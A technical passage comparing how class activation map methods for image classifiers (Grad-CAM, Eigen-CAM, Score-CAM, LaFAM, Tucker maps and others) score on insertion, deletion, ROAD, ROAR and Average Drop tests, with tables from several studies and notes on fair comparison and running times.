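We can calculate the insertion and deletion scores for the picture of the dog and the cat, using the pooled head and assuming that hiding a cell sets its activations to zero. For "cat", original CAM's map before ReLU ranks the cat's corner first and the dog's corner last. In the insertion test, restoring the cat's corner gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. Restoring the two empty corners doesn't change the probability, and restoring the dog's corner lowers it to 0.62. The insertion score is the average of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.62, which is 0.87. In the deletion test, the probability is 0.076 after each of the first three steps and 0.5 after the last, when every cell is hidden, so the average is 0.18.

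ReLU sets all negative cells to zero, so the dog's corner ties with the empty ones, and when it is restored depends on how the software breaks ties. For maps with large blank areas, such as HiResCAM's, tie-breaking can determine the order in which much of the image is restored.

Insertion measures whether the top pixels are enough for the prediction, and methods that weight channels by revealing parts of the image measure nearly the same thing. This may be why the formula search by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues selected Score-CAM when it used an insertion test. Somebody still has to choose the measure, so human bias can enter there, although they suggest that choosing formulas by such a measure removes it. In the tests by Poppi and colleagues, Score-CAM had the best Average Drop of the real methods on all six networks, the best insertion score on five and the best deletion score on four. This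 pattern is consistent with the overlap between method and measure, though Score-CAM also did well on deletion.

Neither insertion nor deletion is reliable on its own. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.7% on insertion (higher is better) and Grad-CAM 19.6%, even though nearly all the pixels in Fake-CAM's map have tied values, so their order is arbitrary. On deletion (lower is better), Grad-CAM did better, with 11.1% against Fake-CAM's 32.9%.

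Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, argue that the insertion and deletion areas are equivalent if both tests hide pixels in the same way. This is true of the deletion formula in their paper, which removes the least important pixels first and is therefore the insertion test in reverse. The usual deletion test removes the most important pixels first and can disagree with insertion.

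### What replaces the hidden pixels

Researchers don't agree on what should replace the hidden pixels. Møller and colleagues follow the common practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred copy for both, averaging over a window about a tenth of the image's width (23 pixels for a 224-pixel image). The "insertion scores" in two papers can therefore come from different tests.

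A poor replacement for deleted patches can hide the difference between a good map and a random one. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a transformer that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. A transformer processes an image as a set of patches, and they deleted these patches in four ways. Two methods replaced patches with values darker or brighter than any in the test scans, and a third used the scan's own minimum value. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation. The table shows the deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's own attention weights.

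| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead all four columns of Poolpol and colleagues' results, and HiResCAM is last of the six methods in each, although the paper concludes that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. The distance from random changes far more than the ranking does. Grad-CAM beats a random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black patches, probably because a few impossibly dark patches disrupt the network wherever they fall. The study covers one classifier, which was right on 57% of 116 test scans.

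Møller and colleagues found a similar result in a small check on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score for three methods, using noise, zeros and blur in turn as replacements. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but the gap between the top two was 0.20 with zeros and 0.06 with blur.

The replacement can also suit one class better than another. In the brain scans studied by Akter and colleagues, the ordinary classifier had an insertion score of 0.96 and a deletion score of 0.69 for meningioma, one of three tumour types, but only 0.43 and 0.07 for pituitary tumours. Meningioma would score high on both tests if the network tended to classify partly blanked scans as meningioma, whatever the heatmap. An added training objective improved localization for every tumour type, but it worsened the insertion score for meningioma to 0.90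 and improved its deletion score to 0.41. Over all types, insertion improved and deletion worsened, so a gain in localization doesn't predict whether a given faithfulness score will improve or worsen.

Li and colleagues tested DiffCAM with ROAD, short for "remove and debias". To keep the altered image realistic, ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, then measures the change in the network's confidence or accuracy. The four neighbours at the sides have a weight of 1/6 each and the four at the corners 1/12 each, so if the side pixels are 100 and the corner pixels are 40, the new value is 80 before noise. When a whole area is missing, ROAD solves for all its pixels together. Smooth filling should reduce the advantage of methods tuned to grey or black masks, but large interpolated patches still don't occur in camera images.

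ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Suppose the original accuracy is 76%, and removing 30% of the pixels lowers it to 60% when a method chooses them and to 70% when they are chosen at random. The method has then found pixels that are more informative than average. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods performed close to random in the benchmark that introduced this procedure.

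In ROAR, however, as in the similar test of the SMOE scale, the retrained network can use cues that the original ignored. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the label, since a dog-shaped hole suggests a dog. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information about the label more than what the original network used. Self-derived weights are at little disadvantage in such a test, because a map that covers the only object in each picture removes much of the information about its label, even if the map was made without using the classifier.

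### One class or several

Chattopadhyay et al. and Møller et al. score only the predicted class, which also hides the main weakness of class-agnostic maps. The table shows the scores for both classes in the dog and cat picture, which the network classifies as "cat".

| Order of pixels | Insertion, "cat" | Insertion, "dog" | Deletion, "cat" | Deletion, "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAM, before ReLU | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
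| Eigen-CAM | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Average over random orders | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

For "cat", Eigen-CAM is clearly better than chance. For "dog", it is worse than chance on both tests, because its map leads the tests to restore or remove the cat first. A study that tested only the predicted class would miss the failure on "dog".

Scoring every class removes the advantage completely. The probabilities that softmax assigns to one image always add up to one. A class-agnostic map gives the same order of pixels for every class, and therefore the same sequence of altered images, so

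$$\sum_c \mathrm{Ins}_c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_c P_c(\text{top } i \text{ restored}) = 1$$

Over all $N$ classes, a class-agnostic map has an average insertion score of exactly $1/N$, whatever it looks like, and so does a random order. The same is true of deletion. Eigen-CAM's two insertion scores add up to 1, while those of original CAM add up to 1.66 because it uses a different order for each class. Averaging over all of ImageNet's thousand classes would be an odd test in practice, since most are absent from any one picture. Testing a few plausible classes is more sensible, but a class-agnostic map can then raise its average only by keeping their combined probability high, not by telling them apart.

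Poolpol and colleagues measured how much class information contributes on the MRI scans. Using attention masking, they compared each method's original maps with versions averaged over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and its insertion score fell from 0.637 to 0.528, not far from the random scores of 0.512 and 0.505. HiResCAM's scores changed much less, from 0.417 to 0.421 for deletion and from 0.583 to 0.568 for insertion. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which turn evidence against a class into evidence for it, so part of Grad-CAM's loss may come from that change.

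### Optimizing the score directly

Several recent methods maximize the insertion score directly, although a high score doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into 64 regions and builds on a greedy search, which keeps adding the region that most raises the class's probability. Its addition, TRACE, first searches for a good group of regions to start with, since some regions are useful only in combination. On images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, starting from this group raised the insertion score from 0.8407 to 0.8478 but worsened the deletion score from 0.1301 to 0.1420.

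Møller and colleagues train a second network to predict the ranking of pixels. At each training step they choose a random number $k$, keep the top $k$ pixels and adjust the second network to raise the original network's confidence in its prediction. They trained the second network on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others. Across four networks, the insertion score minus the deletion score averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which uses random masks, and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. On VGG-16 the new method ranked fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. They argue that optimizing the insertion and deletion curves is the principled choice for anyone who accepts those curves as a definition of faithfulness. They varied the replacement pixels in training to guard against overfitting to one kind, but they did not test whether the original network reaches its prediction in the same way on the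 altered images as on the full ones.

Zhang and McMillan (2025) made that check in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They optimized the insertion curve directly, using nested soft masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image. On ImageNet, the optimized maps had insertion scores of 0.729 for VGG-16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50. Grad-CAM scored 0.453 and 0.563, and Score-CAM 0.486 and 0.554. However, the optimized maps were fragmented and had the worst deletion scores of all the methods, 0.185 and 0.207.

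To find out whether the high scores came from the original computation, Zhang and McMillan took the unaltered image and set channels of a late layer to zero one by one, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the prediction's probability most. They stopped when the probability had fallen by half. With those channels still at zero, they ran the insertion test again and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without the supporting channels}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

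If the ordinary score is 0.5 and the second score is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4, so 40% of the score remains without those channels. For the optimized maps, $\rho$ was 0.793 on VGG-16 and 0.822 on ResNet-50, compared with between 0.357 and 0.458 for all the other methods tested. Removing the same number of random channels left $\rho$ at about 0.995, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the difference.

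The optimized masks had produced the same prediction in a different way. In a further test on an entirely black image, optimization still made VGG-16 predict the requested class in 94.7% of cases and ResNet-50 in 97.1%. The evidence for the class must have come from the pattern of the mask itself.

Zhang and McMillan then blocked updates that moved the network's internal activations further from their values for the original image. In the strictest version, the insertion scores fell to 0.512 and 0.590, still above those of the CAM methods, and $\rho$ fell to 0.360 and 0.422. They caution that $\rho$ can rank methods but has no threshold above which a map counts as faithful, and that setting channels to zero may itself create unnatural states.

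These results show how far a high insertion score can diverge from faithfulness, but they don't show that CAM methods exploit the test in this way. Score-CAM's $\rho$ was 0.361 and 0.418, slightly lower than Grad-CAM's 0.388 and 0.433, even though Score-CAM chooses its weights from masked images. Zhang and McMillan didn't test Opti-CAM, which optimizes more directly. But Opti-CAM can adjust only one weight per activation map, so it has much less room to produce misleading patterns than a method that adjusts every pixel.

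### A minimum fair comparison

Comparing scores from different papers doesn't show which source of weights is better. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Poppi and colleagues report insertion scores of 0.196 for Grad-CAM and 0.470 for Score-CAM, a gap of 0.27. Zhang and McMillan report 0.453 and 0.486, a gap of 0.03.

A fair test would compute the activation maps once, for one trained network, one target layer and one set of images, and then change only the channel weights. Every method would use the same ReLU, upscaling, normalization and rule for ties. Zhang and McMillan come close to this when they recompute all maps with the same images, target classes, resolution and replacement pixels, but they score only the predicted class. Two networks would be better than one, because a pooled network such as ResNet-50 provides exact contributions to the class score as a reference, and a network with a deep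 head such as VGG-16 would show what happens when gradients vary and saturate.

A method's weights need to be compared with controls as well as with other methods' weights. Giving every channel the weight $1/K$ shows how well the activation maps score when no channel is favoured. Random weights show how much of a method's score any weighted sum would achieve. A stricter control shuffles a method's own weights among the channels, which keeps their sizes but breaks their connection with the maps. If the shuffled weights score as well as the originals, the method gains nothing from matching weights to channels. Ranking pixels, or patches the size of one cell, in random order would give the chance-level score that a useful method should beat.

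The experimenter should score each map against at least two target classes, such as the prediction and another object in the picture, and report the results for each class separately. The report should include both insertion and deletion, with at least two kinds of replacement pixels. Since Score-CAM and Opti-CAM use zeros to compute their weights, at least one kind should be something other than zeros, such as ROAD's interpolation. Average Drop gives broad maps an advantage, so anyone who also wants to use it can first give all the maps the same distribution of brightness, by sorting each map's pixels and assigning the same list of values in that order.

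A useful comparison would report how much each method outscores uniform weights for each class on the same images. If self-derived weights beat uniform weights only for the predicted class, they would have found the dominant object. If external weights did not beat uniform weights for any class, the head's information would have been lost before it reached the heatmap.

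## Published comparisons of external and self-derived weights

LaFAM gives every channel the same weight, so comparing it with Grad-CAM shows how much Grad-CAM gains over uniform weights. Karjauv and Albayrak made that comparison in 2024 but measured only localization. The main tests of faithfulness compare Grad-CAM with Eigen-CAM, and their results depend heavily on how the test is run. Most of the scores come from researchers testing their own methods.

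### LaFAM against Grad-CAM

Karjauv and Albayrak used the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They scored both methods against human-drawn masks on 11,294 images from ImageNet and 753 from PASCAL VOC 2012. The table gives the results as percentages, and higher is better. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is, and the other five metrics measure how well it matches the mask.

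| Measure | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, LaFAM | PASCAL, Grad-CAM | PASCAL, LaFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 94.00 | 90.67 | 90.83 | 91.23 |
| Sparseness | 42.74 | 34.82 | 44.39 | 36.20 |
| Share of brightness inside the mask | 50.28 | 45.89 | 40.44 | 37.13 |
| Share of top-ranked pixels inside the mask | 62.22 | 59.50 | 53.53 | 53.94 |
| Top-K intersection | 75.07 | 69.09 | 65.46 | 63.42 |
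| Area under the ROC curve | 83.12 | 80.45 | 82.87 | 84.00 |

Grad-CAM led on every measure for ImageNet, but on only three of the six for PASCAL. LaFAM's 0.4-point lead in the PASCAL pointing game is a difference of three pictures. The PASCAL test also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because Grad-CAM explained the ImageNet label the network predicted, while the mask outlines an object from PASCAL's own categories. If the network based its prediction on something else in the picture, Grad-CAM can highlight the right evidence and still miss the mask.

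The small gaps on both data sets suggest that this network's last layer is already most active on the main object. Class information adds a little precision, at least in pictures with a single annotated category.

### Encoders without a classifier

The order reversed for the self-supervised encoders SimCLR and SwAV, where LaFAM outperformed RELAX, the external method, on ImageNet and on all six measures on PASCAL. In the PASCAL pointing game, for example, LaFAM scored 94.68% on SimCLR and 93.62% on SwAV, compared with 91.63% and 82.73% for RELAX.

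The change of baseline may explain part of this reversal. RELAX used coarse 7 × 7 masks, and Karjauv and Albayrak acknowledge that finer and more numerous masks could improve it. The scores also measure localization, and the background may be useful to an encoder. For a picture of a gymnast in front of a crowd, Bouayed and colleagues' maps for classifiers highlight the gymnast and the balance beam, while their maps for self-supervised encoders also highlight the crowd. They suggest that the crowd helps such an encoder tell this picture from others. If so, a map that includes the crowd could be faithful yet overlap poorly with a mask of the gymnast.

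Bouayed and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by multiplying each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by its heatmap and measuring the squared difference between the new embedding and the original. Across five encoders, their own method, the Tucker map, reduced this error by 32% to 73% relative to Eigen-CAM. It also raised the overlap with object masks on 1,449 PASCAL images by 6 to 14 percentage points.

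Like Average Drop, the embedding error favours broad maps. The comparison also has no external baseline. Bouayed and colleagues argue that methods such as Grad-CAM are hard to adapt to encoders in a principled way, and they did not include RELAX. Their results can therefore help someone choose between two self-derived methods but don't show whether either is better than an external one.

### Tucker maps on classifiers

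For classifiers, Bouayed and colleagues did include external methods. They tested ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt on all 50,000 validation images, using the true label as the class, and they recommend the last convolutional layer as the target. The first three rows of the table show their 2024 results, where the "new method" is the Tucker map. The last three rows show results that Sahar and colleagues published in 2026, where the "new method" is ADAPT-CAM, which uses external weights. All figures are percentages. A lower Average Drop and a higher Increase in Confidence are better. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

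| Network and images | Drop, Grad-CAM | Drop, Eigen-CAM | Drop, new method | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Eigen-CAM | Increase, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 50,000 from ImageNet | 13.01 | 38.51 | 16.86 | 44.52 | 21.41 | 37.27 |
| VGG-16, 50,000 from ImageNet | 17.58 | 47.32 | 26.74 | 40.32 | 17.11 | 27.50 |
| ConvNeXt, 50,000 from ImageNet | 32.49 | 36.24 | 30.85 | 14.67 | 9.69 | 9.36 |
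| DenseNet-121, 500 from ImageNet | 52.79 | 48.97 | 16.76 | 10.80 | 3.10 | 34.60 |
| ResNet-50, 500 from ImageNet | 54.11 | 55.97 | 19.12 | 7.85 | 5.80 | 25.80 |
| ResNet-50, 500 flower pictures | 32.97 | 31.33 | 21.84 | 11.12 | 3.80 | 16.12 |

In the 2024 test, Grad-CAM beat Eigen-CAM on both measures for all three networks, by a wide margin on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM also beat the Tucker map on those two networks. Bouayed and colleagues accept that methods with access to the label do better on classifiers because they use more information.

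ConvNeXt is the exception. The Tucker map had a slightly lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM there, although its Increase in Confidence was worse. Some external methods did very badly on this network, with Average Drops of 51.74% for Ablation-CAM and 80.32% for Grad-CAM++, while Opti-CAM had the best score, 19.60%. One possible reason is that ConvNeXt's last activations can be negative, unlike those of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so it misses the support that a class gets when the gradient and activation are both negative. Opti-CAM has a built-in advantage on Average Drop, yet it scored 26.45% on ResNet-50, twice Grad-CAM's score.

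Bouayed and colleagues report that the Tucker map improved on Eigen-CAM by about 50% on most models and by 56.97% on VGG-16. The VGG-16 figure is the Tucker map's Average Drop divided by Eigen-CAM's, so the Tucker map reduced Average Drop by 43% on that model. The reduction was 56% on ResNet-50 and 15% on ConvNeXt.

Even so, these two self-derived methods differ almost as much as Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM do. On ResNet-50, the Average Drop was 22 points lower for the Tucker map than for Eigen-CAM, and 26 points lower for Grad-CAM than for Eigen-CAM. A full Tucker decomposition should not by itself change the channel weights, so much of the 22-point difference may come from details such as centring or taking absolute values. Bouayed and colleagues also observe that the Tucker maps highlight more of the image.

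Results from their multivector versions fit this explanation. These versions take the absolute values of the maps from all the singular vectors, so that the maps cannot cancel, and add them up in proportion to their singular values. With this change, Eigen-CAM's Average Drop fell from 38.51% to 22.69% on ResNet-50 and from 47.32% to 25.64% on VGG-16, though it rose slightly on ConvNeXt. The change added no information from the head, so we can't treat Grad-CAM's lead in Average Drop as a direct measure of how much the head's information helps.

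### The 2026 test with ADAPT-CAM

Sahar and colleagues also measured insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) for the predicted class, in 50 steps. They targeted the final convolutional layer and used 500 random images from each data set. They invented neither Grad-CAM nor Eigen-CAM, so they had no obvious stake in which did better.

| Network and images | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Score-CAM | Insertion, Eigen-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Score-CAM | Deletion, Eigen-CAM |
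|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.517 | 0.471 | 0.526 | 0.097 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.458 | 0.093 | 0.116 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-50, flowers | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.534 | 0.259 | 0.226 | 0.288 |

Eigen-CAM beat both external methods on DenseNet-121. On ResNet-50, its results depended on the images. With ImageNet images, it had the best deletion score of the three methods but the worst insertion score. With flower images, it had the worst deletion score and the second-best insertion score.

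Across the four measures and three settings, Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM each won six of the twelve comparisons, but many of those wins are too small to mean much. Sahar and colleagues report a standard error for every score. If we treat the two methods' scores as independent, only four of the twelve gaps are more than twice their combined standard error. Grad-CAM leads in all four: insertion on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, deletion on flowers, and Increase in Confidence on DenseNet-121 and on flowers. Because both methods explained the same pictures, an analysis of the difference on each picture might find other real gaps, but that can't be done from the published averages.

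The most consistent result is Eigen-CAM's low Increase in Confidence. It scored lowest of all seven methods in each of the three settings, and below Grad-CAM on all three networks in the 2024 test. Confidence in a class often rises when masking hides something that supports a rival class. A map computed without reference to the class can't target those regions, so it should produce fewer such rises. Sahar and colleagues explain the flower results similarly. Eigen-CAM highlights the dominant flower, which keeps enough evidence for the best Average Drop among the older methods, but it does not strengthen the evidence for one species over another.

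ADAPT-CAM beat Eigen-CAM on every measure in every setting, but by widely varying margins. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its Average Drop was 19.12%, compared with 55.97% for Eigen-CAM, but its deletion score was only slightly better, at 0.084 compared with 0.088. The large gain in Average Drop could come partly from broader maps, which may not affect deletion.

Two irregularities make small differences in these tables hard to trust. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should match at the last layer of DenseNet-121, yet their insertion scores there were 0.517 and 0.444. The cause could be taking the activations before the last ReLU or a difference in the code. The gap is eight times that between Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM. ADAPT-CAM's insertion score on DenseNet-121 also differed between tests, at 0.582 in the main test and 0.674 in a follow-up on 250 ImageNet images.

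In the 2024 test, Bouayed and colleagues also report identical scores for Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM on ResNet-50, as the algebra requires, with an Average Drop of 13.01% and an Increase in Confidence of 44.52%. Sahar and colleagues report an Average Drop of 54.11% for Grad-CAM on the same network. Their standard error is 1.4 points, so random choice of images can't explain the difference. The two studies also used different class labels, but that seems unlikely to account for a fourfold gap. Eigen-CAM's Average Drop was three times Grad-CAM's in the study by Bouayed and colleagues and almost equal to it in the study by Sahar and colleagues.

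Neither study scored a second class in the same picture, and Karjauv and Albayrak discarded masks with several classes. All three comparisons therefore leave out the case where self-derived weights should do worst.

### Transformers

Sahar and colleagues also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, but without Eigen-CAM. The closest substitute in their results is Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Like Eigen-CAM, it gives the same map for every class, but it is not self-derived in the sense used here because it draws on many layers.

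Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM on both networks. Its insertion scores were 0.840 on DINOv2 and 0.727 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.786 and 0.628 for Grad-CAM, and its deletion scores were also better. So a class-agnostic map can do better than a class-specific one on a test that scores only the predicted class.

The target layer may have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. Sahar and colleagues took the patch features from the output of the final block. In a standard ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only a separate class token at that point, so the patches no longer affect the class score and their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM could produce a meaningful map only if the activations came from an earlier point or the classifier pooled the patches. Eigen-CAM would produce a map even if the patch features had no effect on the class score.

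### Tests with only external weights

Cai tested ShapleyCAM on the full ImageNet validation set with twelve networks, including four Swin transformers, but compared it only with gradient methods and a control that gave each activation map a random weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. With ResNet-50 and the layer before pooling, random weights had an Average Drop of 67.35% and an Increase in Confidence of 8.24%, compared with 13.84% and 40.05% for Grad-CAM.

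Gaps this large show that an arbitrary weighted sum of activation maps is not enough. But the random maps were also dimmer, with an average brightness of 20% compared with 38% for Grad-CAM, which worsens their Average Drop scores. Cai did not include LaFAM, so the results don't show how much of Grad-CAM's advantage would remain over uniform weights.

SyCAM's tests have no self-derived baseline. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues mention Eigen-CAM as background but compare SyCAM's formulas with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Their results do show how much the choice of external method matters. They used 3,925 images from ten ImageNet classes, blurred or restored 30 grid cells one after another, and defined both scores so that higher is better.

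| Network and test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.608 | 0.601 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.535 | 0.540 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.334 | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.352 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Grad-CAM scored best on ResNet-50, where its weights match the classifier's. On VGG-16, which has a deeper head, Ablation-CAM scored best on deletion and Score-CAM on insertion, and the same two methods scored best on VGG-19. We would expect this pattern if gradients are accurate for a pooled head and less accurate for a deep one. Grad-CAM's lead on ResNet-50 is fragile, though, since Ablation-CAM overtook it on deletion when the test changed only 10 cells instead of 30. Scores for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 aren't comparable, because 30 cells cover 61% of ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid but only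 15% of VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid.

A self-derived method could beat one external method and lose to another on the same pictures. In the 2026 test on DenseNet-121, Eigen-CAM scored 0.526 on insertion, higher than Grad-CAM but well below Grad-CAM++, which scored 0.578.

In their COVID-19 test, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues scored the same four methods on a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 2,913 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they took the n brightest pixels of the saliency map, where n was the number of pixels in the mask of the infected area, and counted how many fell inside the mask. The share was 18.8% for Ablation-CAM, 18.6% for Grad-CAM, 17.1% for Grad-CAM++ and 15.1% for Score-CAM. SyCAM's formula, which the search had selected for this purpose on the same X-rays, reached 19.7%.

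These shares are low for a network with more than 95% accuracy. Either the maps are poor or the network relies partly on something other than the infected area. A score for Eigen-CAM would have been ambiguous in the same way.

### Maps after a hostile retraining

Piland and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight on stability. They fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers for one epoch towards a false saliency target covering the image border, to make the heatmaps misleading while keeping the predictions accurate. They then measured the mean squared difference between each method's maps before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 images.

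Eigen-CAM's maps changed less than Grad-CAM's on three of the four networks. On Inception-v3, they changed by 0.051, compared with 0.255 for Grad-CAM. But on ConvNeXt, Eigen-CAM's maps changed the most of the twelve methods, by 0.173, compared with 0.111 for Grad-CAM. The maps from DiffGradCAM, Piland and colleagues' own method, changed less than Eigen-CAM's on all four networks when the method subtracted the mean of the other class scores. DiffGradCAM uses external weights, so maps can be stable without self-derived weights.

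The test doesn't measure faithfulness, because retraining alters the network and a faithful map may have to change with it. Piland and colleagues consider insertion and deletion unsuitable for this kind of attack, because those tests measure how the output responds to pixel changes, not whether someone has manipulated the map.

### Running times

Self-derived weights can be slower to compute than gradient-based ones, even though they need no gradients. Piland and colleagues timed each method on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, averaging 100 maps after ten warm-up runs. Grad-CAM took 52 milliseconds per map, XGrad-CAM 54, HiResCAM 57, Eigen-CAM 79 and Score-CAM 1,160. Eigen-CAM was slower than every method in the comparison except Score-CAM, presumably because decomposing the activations takes longer than a partial backward pass.

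Tucker maps are even slower, taking about 2.5 times as long as Eigen-CAM according to Bouayed and colleagues. That would be roughly 200 milliseconds if the ratio held on the same hardware. LaFAM should be faster than any of these because it only averages the activations after a forward pass, but Karjauv and Albayrak give no timings.

Score-CAM's running time is a practical obstacle on large data sets. With ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Cai reports 30 minutes for Grad-CAM, 40 minutes for ShapleyCAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. Cai left out gradient-free methods for this reason. Score-CAM took at least 64 times as long as Grad-CAM, compared with 22 times in the timings by Piland and colleagues. The ratio depends on the number of channels and on how many masked images the hardware can process at once.

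In these timings, Eigen-CAM, the self-derived method, takes 27 milliseconds longer per picture than Grad-CAM. That difference will rarely matter for a single picture, but it adds up to about 22 minutes over 50,000 pictures.
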